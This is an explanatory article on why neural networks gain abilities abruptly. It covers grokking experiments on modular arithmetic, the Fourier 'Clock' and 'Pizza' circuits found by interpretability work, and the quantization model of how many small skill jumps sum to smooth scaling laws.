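# Mechanistic explanations of abrupt capability gains: grokking and the quantization model

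## What is a sudden capability gain, and what is grokking?

A sudden capability gain is a sharp improvement in what a neural network can do, after a long stretch with little or no sign of the ability. Researchers have reported such gains in single networks during training, and across families of networks as the networks get larger. The gains are puzzling because the standard overall measure of a language model's quality improves gradually and predictably. They also complicate safety testing, because a harmful ability absent from small models may appear in a large one without warning.

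Two lines of research try to explain sudden capability gains by what happens inside the network. One studies the inner workings of small networks that "grok", meaning they memorize their training examples early and learn the general rule much later. The other, the quantization model, treats smooth overall progress as the sum of many small skills, each of which a network learns all at once. Both bear on a wider debate about whether large models acquire abilities abruptly or only seem to because of how researchers score them.

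### Training, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At each step of training, the network produces answers for a batch of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved those answers. The examples used for training are the training set. Researchers hold back other examples as a test set, which many papers call a "validation set". Only results on the test set show whether the network can handle cases it has not seen.

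Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Training reduces a finer measure, the loss. If a network gives the right answer a probability p, its loss on that example is usually −ln p. The loss is about 4.6 if the network spreads its guesses evenly over 97 possible answers, 0.69 if it gives the right answer a probability of one half, and zero if it is certain of the right answer. Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%, the loss drops from 4.6 to 0.9, but the network's top answer is still wrong. Loss can also be higher than that of blind guessing if the network puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers.

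A network can do well on its training set by memorizing the answers or by generalizing, which means finding a rule that also works on unseen examples. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), engineers usually stop training when the test loss starts to rise because they expect no further improvement.

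One common remedy for overfitting is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. Training then favors both a high probability for the correct answer and small weights (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*). This penalizes a solution that needs many large weights to store individual answers more than it penalizes a compact rule.

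A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is an average over a very large number of these predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this average falls as a power law with the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For parameters alone, L = c · N^(−α), where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same factor, which is about 0.79 if α is 0.1. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line, which developers can extend to estimate the loss of a model they have not yet built. The line cannot keep going down forever, because even a perfect model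 could not fully predict text.

Developers still rely on loss in this way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A scaling law relates loss to resources and doesn't predict when those resources will be used, so a curve that is smooth in model size can still bend sharply when plotted by date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

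### Abilities that appear with size

The smooth curve describes an average, and Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that particular abilities often do not follow it. Their clearest case is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI published in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

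Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave such cases their usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", and add that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' performance curve. In the graphs they collected, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the threshold was about 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

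That fivefold difference suggests that the threshold is not a property of arithmetic itself. Wei and colleagues say it can shift with data quality and training details. They list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM (62 billion parameters) beat random guessing while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. They also concede that scoring without partial credit may account for some of the abruptness.

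The loss averaged over all text falls smoothly and predictably, yet some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Both can be true because any one task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average. But this difference in scale doesn't explain why a given ability should jump at all, or why the average should follow a power law.

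A jump in ability as models get larger is also different from a jump during training. Researchers found the GPT-3 jump by comparing separate networks after each had finished training, so the comparison cannot show whether the 175-billion-parameter model learned addition suddenly or gradually. Finding that out requires following a single network through its training. The best-known case of a jump during training comes from models hundreds of thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

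### The grokking experiments

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums it took to train a model to add any two numbers. The models memorized the sums and failed on new ones. Then some experiments ran for days instead of the intended hours, and when the researchers came back, the models could add. Alethea Power, who led the team, later told a conference that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training, Quanta Magazine reports. The team took the word "grok" from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined it for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed.

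Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, followed up the accident with a systematic study. They had a network fill in the missing entries of a table, as in a Sudoku. The table lists the results of an operation on two inputs, such as division modulo 97. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, as hours do on a clock. Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since division by zero is excluded. The researchers train the network on some of the entries and test it on the rest.

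The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no order, so nothing marks 49 as the neighbor of 50. It can learn about a symbol only from the equations in which that symbol appears. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) and addition modulo 96 are the same problem for the network, because renaming the symbols turns one operation's table into the other's.

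The model was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. When trained on half of the division table, it had about 86 parameters for each training equation, which is still plenty for memorizing them.

In the best-known run, which trained on that half of the division table, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the unseen half, there was very little sign of generalization until about step 100,000, and accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen equations rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. An engineer following the usual practice would have stopped the run within the first few thousand steps and concluded that the network had only memorized the training data.

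Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network fits its training data almost perfectly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it by two times, one when training accuracy becomes nearly perfect and a much later one when test accuracy does.

The rise in accuracy looks abrupt in the famous graph of this run because the time axis is logarithmic, so the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps takes up no more room than the stretch from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis one meter long, the network would finish memorizing within the first millimeter, accuracy on unseen equations would stay near chance for about ten centimeters, and the climb, which took hundreds of thousands of steps, would be spread over much of the remaining ninety. The delay before the climb is more striking than its speed. Graphs of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic axis too,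 for model size or computation. For example, the two GPT-3 models that scored 8% and 80% on addition differ in size by a factor of thirteen.

### What makes the delay longer or shorter

With less training data, the network took much longer to generalize. Power and colleagues measured this on S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation is to carry out one rearrangement after another. When the training set held around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the table, going from 30% to 25% makes the time five to eight times as long. The time to memorize hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tending to shrink with less data. Within a range of training-set sizes, the network still reached 100% accuracy on unseen equations. With much more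 data, the delay mostly disappeared, and the training and validation curves rose nearly together. Grokking was typical only near the smallest training set from which the network could generalize at all.

Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, helped more than any other change the team tried. It more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values helped less, and adding random noise to training also helped. The team left weight decay out of the famous division run to bring out how late generalization can begin. Weight decay therefore makes grokking faster, but it cannot be the whole cause in this setting, because the network grokked without it.

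The network failed to generalize on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized the training examples but did not generalize within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Complexity alone does not obviously explain the failure, since the network did learn a hybrid operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. A longer run might have ended differently, because the division result shows that a network can generalize long after it seems to have stopped learning.

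The team also mixed up to 1,000 wrong answers into the training data. The networks memorized all of them and still generalized about as well as before. They clearly had more than enough capacity to memorize the entire training set, which makes it stranger that they went on to find the rule.

Later work has confirmed the effect and narrowed the conditions for it. Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. All of them memorized their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used a network of about 12,000 parameters and repeated each experiment with different random starting conditions. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalized rose from 20% to 90% and then collapsed to zero. Ootani also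 found that three dramatic effects seen in single runs vanished when the runs were repeated, which is a reason to be cautious about any explanation based on one training curve.

Whether a model groks also depends on its size. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) again used half of the modular division table as training data, but varied the size of the transformer. The smallest models learned neither the training half nor the held-out half. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, even when, by Song and Ye's estimate, they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. A consistent delay appeared only above a certain size, roughly where models could memorize a random table of equal complexity faster than they could learn to divide. Grokking therefore occurs when a network memorizes the training data much faster than it learns the general rule, and many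 networks learn the same arithmetic without it.

### What the discovery left open

Power and colleagues described grokking but did not explain it. The division network had been getting almost every training equation right for about 99,000 steps before it began to generalize. With the errors that normally drive learning nearly gone, it is not obvious what was still moving the weights towards a better solution. The team conjectured that the randomness of training gradually pushes a network towards "flat" solutions, which still work when the weights shift a little, and that these generalize better. In a preliminary check on S5, flatter networks did tend to have higher validation accuracy (the rank correlation between sharpness and accuracy was about −0.80). This result is suggestive, but a correlation across finished networks cannot show that flatness came before generalization.

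They also did not work out what the successful networks were computing. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a loop, with each number linked to the one eight places further on. The network had recovered the circular order of the numbers from symbols that carried no order. But the plot did not show what algorithm the network used, or whether the circle formed abruptly when accuracy rose or gradually during the long plateau. Neel Nanda, a researcher who specializes in reverse-engineering neural networks, set out to answer both questions by training an even simpler version of the network and working out the algorithm from its weights.

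## What happens inside a network when it groks?

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them, with weight decay. Each step used all the training pairs, so it was one epoch, or full pass through the training set. The network soon got every training pair right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. The team then worked out from the trained weights which algorithm the network had learned.

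### Addition as rotation

The network adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then another, much like the hand of a clock. It converts each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. At frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once in their usual order. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn and end almost where they began. Neighbors on that circle are therefore numbers eight apart, as in the loop that Power and colleagues had plotted.

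The network then combines the two inputs. Writing w for 2πk/113, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The left-hand sides are the coordinates of a + b on the circle. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because 113 moves always make a whole number of turns. The network does the multiplications in the attention layer, which combines information from different input positions, and in a layer of 512 neurons after it.

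Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, or logit. Each of five "key frequencies" (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) contributes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up these cosines and picks the candidate with the highest total.

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones are:

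| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, 17, so a tiny error anywhere in the network could put 25 ahead. With all five frequencies, 25 falls far behind, and even the highest-scoring wrong answers, 33 and 1, get only about half the score of the right answer.

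### Evidence for the algorithm

The formula fits the network closely. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores across all 113 × 113 × 113 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variance. The weights from the neurons to the scores can be approximated using ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55%.

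To check that the good fit wasn't a coincidence, Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation, a method called ablation. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one key frequency from the scores, but not when they removed any other frequency. When they deleted everything the neurons contributed along the ten directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers. When they removed everything but the key frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so what the formula leaves out is mostly noise that makes the network slightly worse.

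Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four key frequencies. Every other network in the study that trained with weight decay and generalized also learned it, though the fit was sometimes looser. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the scores.

### Three phases of training

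Once Nanda's team knew the finished algorithm, they could look for its beginnings in earlier snapshots of the network. They wanted a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before a sudden change in behavior and is causally linked to it. The idea comes from Boaz Barak and colleagues' *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), which studied networks learning to tell whether a few bits hidden in a longer string contain an odd or even number of ones. Barak's team derived their measure from a proof that training would amplify a certain mechanism, while Nanda's team derived theirs from a circuit they had found in a trained network.

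They used two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores. It falls as the rotation circuit gets better at the task.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies, and nothing else, are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had previously memorized.

The network memorized the training data until epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the key frequencies were contributing nothing. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss started to fall and the weights shrank. During this phase, the network was building the circuit and shifting to it for its answers on the training data. The team calls the last phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, cleanup. Test loss dropped sharply only in this phase,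 as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution and the weights shrank sharply.

Test accuracy improved so late because memorization adds large, meaningless scores to wrong answers on unseen pairs. Suppose the circuit scores the right answer 3 points above a wrong one, but the remaining memorization scores the wrong one 5 points higher. The network gets the sum wrong until that 5 shrinks below 3. Accuracy can therefore jump while the scores change gradually. Consistent with this, the network's accuracy with only the key frequencies rose before its real test accuracy did.

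However, restricted loss fell faster once cleanup began, so the circuit itself was improving more quickly. Nanda and colleagues suspect this is typical of circuits with several parts. Each part is of little use until the others work, so early improvements bring little benefit and later ones bring more and more.

### Why the network abandons its memorized answers

At epoch 1,400 the network already had a solution that worked on all its training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by the size of the weights that solution needs. Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss by raising the right answers' scores, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favors the circuit that produces high scores from small weights, which they call the more efficient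 circuit. If the general rule is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and then gradually shifts its weights to the rule. In a simple simulation with two competing circuits, grokking disappeared when the team removed either condition. Test loss never fell when the rule was inefficient, and it fell at once when the rule was quick to learn.

The theory also predicts that memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each extra example is one more thing to memorize, whereas a general rule already covers it. At some critical size, the two solutions should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested the first prediction on networks trained on random answers, which could only be memorized. With more data, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

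A more surprising prediction is that grokking should be reversible. The team took networks that had generalized perfectly and kept training them on a small subset of the same pairs. When the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. The team named this "ungrokking". As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. They also looked for networks that generalized only partially, using training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, one of them with 83% test accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which allows such cases but doesn't require them, and the team guesses that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

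One of Nanda's results fits less neatly with Varma's account, in which the strength of weight decay should affect how soon a network groks but not whether it does. Networks trained on addition modulo 53 never generalized at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. Perhaps the networks with weaker weight decay needed longer training. The theory also assumes that the rule is slower to learn, and Varma and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

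### Grokking without weight decay

Both accounts so far rely on weight decay. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, Nanda's networks did not grok, and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never began to form. The only other form that worked was dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Yet the best-known run of Power and colleagues grokked with no weight decay. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their explanation incomplete, and speculate that ordinary training has a built-in bias towards efficient solutions that is weaker than that of weight decay.

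Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, identified rounding error as a more mundane obstacle to grokking. To turn scores into probabilities, a network uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Once all the training answers are right, multiplying every score by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answers. After memorization, the networks' weight updates largely just scaled up the scores in this way. The scores kept growing until the computer, working with 32-bit numbers, rounded the probability of the right answer to exactly 1. The loss was then exactly zero, and the signal that strengthens right answers vanished. Prieto's team calls this Softmax Collapse.

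Prieto and colleagues tested the explanation with networks that had no weight decay. With large training sets, the networks began to generalize but stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse came later with 64-bit numbers. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, it came before any progress on the test set. Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly made the networks grok on the same amount of data. In another experiment, the researchers removed the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. The delay disappeared, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

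This largely reconciles the two results. Without regularization, a network has to find the rule before its arithmetic fails, and more data improves its chances. Power's run used half the table and Nanda's used 30%. But rounding may not fully explain why Nanda's network failed. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, point out that Nanda's team used 64-bit numbers. At that precision, the right answer can lead by 36.7 points before the collapse, compared with 16.6 at 32 bits. The network may have reached the higher limit too, or training may have ended too soon. Nanda's main experiment lasted 40,000 epochs, and Power's network generalized very little before step 100,000.

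Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss calculation to eliminate the rounding error. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard calculation reached 61% test accuracy and then fell to 23%, while the corrected one reached 85%. With weight decay, the correction made grokking faster on addition modulo 31, but memorization still came first. Rounding errors can therefore stall or reverse generalization, but they don't cause the delay between memorization and generalization.

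Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to the useless scaling of scores. They argue that weight decay works by counteracting this scaling, and that it takes effect late because scaling at first lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty for larger weights. Their networks without weight decay grokked while their weights grew substantially, so grokking does not require weights to shrink. Efficiency still seems to matter when weight decay is present. The scaling account does not obviously explain why a network that has already found the rule would go back to memorizing when it trains on less data.

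### Do all networks learn the same algorithm?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They call Nanda's algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention layer to give both inputs equal weight, the network could no longer use attention to multiply, and it learned an algorithm they call the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. The midpoint's angle is halfway between theirs, so doubling it gives the angle of the sum.

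The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the center and has no direction. The Pizza formula therefore multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero for opposite inputs. This formula explained about 99% of the variance in the modified network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles reduced this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

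McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one more general procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron responds when the answer lies in a group of numbers close together on its circle. Each group contains many candidates, but the groups at different frequencies overlap only around the right answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by 10% of the maximum score.

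McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes the related hypothesis that Clock and Pizza networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps. The unification convincingly describes what the networks have in common, but it doesn't remove the difference that Zhong's team measured. Anyone tracking a circuit as it forms still needs to know which version to look for.

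### Which frequencies win, and when?

Nanda's five networks ended up using different frequencies, and the 2023 analysis did not explain why. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer an explanation for simpler, two-layer networks. They trained 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 distinct frequencies. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequencies compete during training. Each one's growth depends on its current strength and on how well the neuron's input and output weights line up at that frequency, so a small early advantage compounds until one frequency dominates the neuron. The team compares this to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets.

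They prove the result for small starting weights and a simplified type of neuron. It may not carry over directly to Nanda's transformer, where all the neurons receive the same learned representation of the inputs, so each neuron's frequency may not be determined independently. He and colleagues' network also used all 11 possible frequencies across its neurons, while Nanda's main network used 5 of a possible 56. McCracken's team found that adding a learned input representation or an extra layer reduces the number of frequencies used, but they do not know why.

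Nobody can yet use these findings to predict when a network will grok. Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. They suggest computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. This works without knowing the key frequencies in advance, but it still requires knowing that the network will use rotations. Even with the right measure, they had no way to tell how much it must change before test accuracy jumps. Their five networks all finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, then formed their circuits and generalized at different times.

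## How could many small jumps add up to a smooth scaling law?

Research on grokking follows a small network as it learns one skill. A language model learns many skills from the same text, yet its average loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They call each indivisible thing a model can learn a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might be a fact or an algorithm, such as a method for adding numbers.

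### Three hypotheses and what follows from them

The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text requires a long list of separate quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Larger networks get further down the same list.
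3. The use frequency of a quantum, meaning the share of predictions on which it helps, falls as a power law down the list. For the quantum in position k, it is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

If α is 0.4, for example, the tenth quantum helps on about 1/25 as many predictions as the first, and the hundredth on about 1/630 as many.

To get from these hypotheses to a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount d. A network that has learned the first n quanta still pays this penalty wherever it needs a later one. Its excess loss, the part that further learning could remove, is therefore:

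excess loss = d × (p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + …) ≈ constant × n^(−α)

Here p is how often each missing quantum is used. The exponent is −α rather than −(α+1) because summing the tail of a power law, like integrating it, raises the exponent by one.

With α at 0.4, about 13% of predictions still depend on a quantum the network lacks after it has learned 100 of them, and about 5% do after 1,000. The 1,001st quantum helps on only 0.002% of predictions, so a network could learn it in an instant without visibly bending the average loss curve.

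The exponents for parameters and data come from asking what limits n:

- **Parameters.** If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta. Excess loss falls to 10^(−0.4), or about 40% of its previous value. The parameter exponent is α.
- **Data.** If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, ten times the data brings quanta within reach that are ten times rarer. But these are only about 5.2 times further down the list, because 5.2^1.4 is roughly 10. Excess loss falls to about 52%. The data exponent is α/(α+1), or 0.29 in this example.

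The exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1) if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used. The result does not depend heavily on the penalty d being fixed. If rarer quanta start from a higher loss, the curve is still a power law apart from a small logarithmic correction.

The same list can produce both sudden and gradual progress on tasks. Suppose a task needs the five quanta numbered 1,000 to 1,004 on the list. A network with 999 quanta has none of them, and one that is half a percent larger has all five. If the task instead needs quanta 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the network gains one with each tenfold increase in size, and performance improves gradually as the network grows ten-thousandfold. On this account, GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters would mean that important quanta for addition lie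 close together, in a stretch of the list that only the larger model reached.

### A test with known skills

Nobody has a list of the quanta in natural language, so Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset in which they knew the skills and their frequencies. The task, called multitask sparse parity, uses strings of 600 bits. The first 500 bits contain a single 1, whose position shows which of 500 subtasks applies, and the remaining 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own three positions among those 100, and the network must predict whether they contain an odd or even number of ones.

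The network has to learn from examples which three positions matter, out of 161,700 possible sets. Finding only two of them doesn't help, because the third bit still decides whether the total is odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, which appeared roughly once per batch of 20,000 examples.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly. The team saw the same pattern when they varied the network's size or the amount of data. Each subtask had a rough threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The results for size were noisier, possibly because the random starting weights affect which subtasks a network learns.

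The experiment shows that many jumps can produce a smooth power law. It cannot show that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data. It also does not explain why the loss on each subtask drops suddenly.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, propose an explanation for the sudden drops. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which represent two layers of a network. Both numbers grow slowly while they are small, and as one grows, it speeds up the growth of the other. The skill's strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start and a steep middle, and more frequent skills reach the steep part sooner.

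Nam and colleagues used these equations to derive the same exponents for parameters, data and steps. They also found an exponent for computation, α/(α+2), which applies when a developer divides computation optimally between model size and training time. At α = 0.4, using ten times as much computation cuts excess loss to about 68% of its previous value.

They then compared the model with real networks. For training time, they fitted one constant to a network learning a single parity task, then used it to predict when a network with five tasks would learn each one. The predictions captured the order and timing of the jumps, and a similar approach worked for the amount of data and network size. But the solvable model starts with the skills built in and only has to strengthen them. A real network also has to find the right bits, which is harder, and the fitted constant stands in for that step.

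### Looking for quanta in language models

To see whether real language models behave this way, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models came from Pythia, a family built by the research group EleutherAI, and had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083, so a model with ten times the parameters had about 0.83 times the loss. The team left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend.

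The individual tokens looked less like sparse parity. On some, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics for this difference, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. By this reading, most tokens are polygenic. Unlike in sparse parity, the losses also did not separate into solved and unsolved groups. Losses near zero were the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens that the models predicted very badly.

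These curves are weak evidence for quanta because the theory fits either shape. A sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many. The team acknowledges that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation of gradual improvement. Some sharp drops might also be noise, since they had only one training run for each model size.

For each token in their second test, they computed the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If a model uses the same internal part to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. They took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above 90%, left out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text, and grouped the rest by how similar their gradients were.

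Many of the groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence, so the method had picked out something more abstract than a repeated word. Most groups involved a single token, though usually in similar contexts. In a separate model trained on children's stories, one group consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

If each group is one quantum, a parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that group size falls with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which is compatible with that prediction because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

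However, a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 would fit any parameter exponent from 0.04, where size barely helps, to 0.44, where it helps a great deal. On sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, the method returned about −1.1. It also assumes that every token depends on one quantum, which the team considers unlikely. The groups are better evidence that a model reuses recognizable skills than that skill frequencies explain its scaling law.

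### Where the predicted exponents miss

The theory makes a stricter prediction about how the exponents relate. Loss should fall more slowly with data or training steps than with parameters, because α/(α+1) is always smaller than α. The table compares predictions with measurements, using the α that the researchers chose for sparse parity and the measured parameter exponent for the language models.

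| Setting | α | Predicted exponent for data or steps | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity, steps | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Pythia, steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037–0.06 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020), data | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original fit, data | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, later fit, data | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Chinchilla is a 2022 Google DeepMind study of how best to divide computation between model size and training data. Its original result is close to the prediction, but a later analysis of the same measurements put the data exponent above the parameter exponent, as Kaplan and colleagues had found earlier. The Pythia figures differ from the prediction in the opposite direction. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several more studies and judged them too messy to confirm or refute the theory.

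For sparse parity, part of the error comes from the assumption about learning time. A subtask that was ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, not ten times as the theory assumes. Using the measured ratio raises the predicted step exponent from 0.29 to about 0.35, still well below the measured 0.45. The limited number of subtasks may account for some of the remaining gap, because loss reaches zero once a network has learned all 500, whereas the theory assumes infinitely many.

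Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, attribute the faster learning of rare skills to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the frequent one. They call this the Domino effect.

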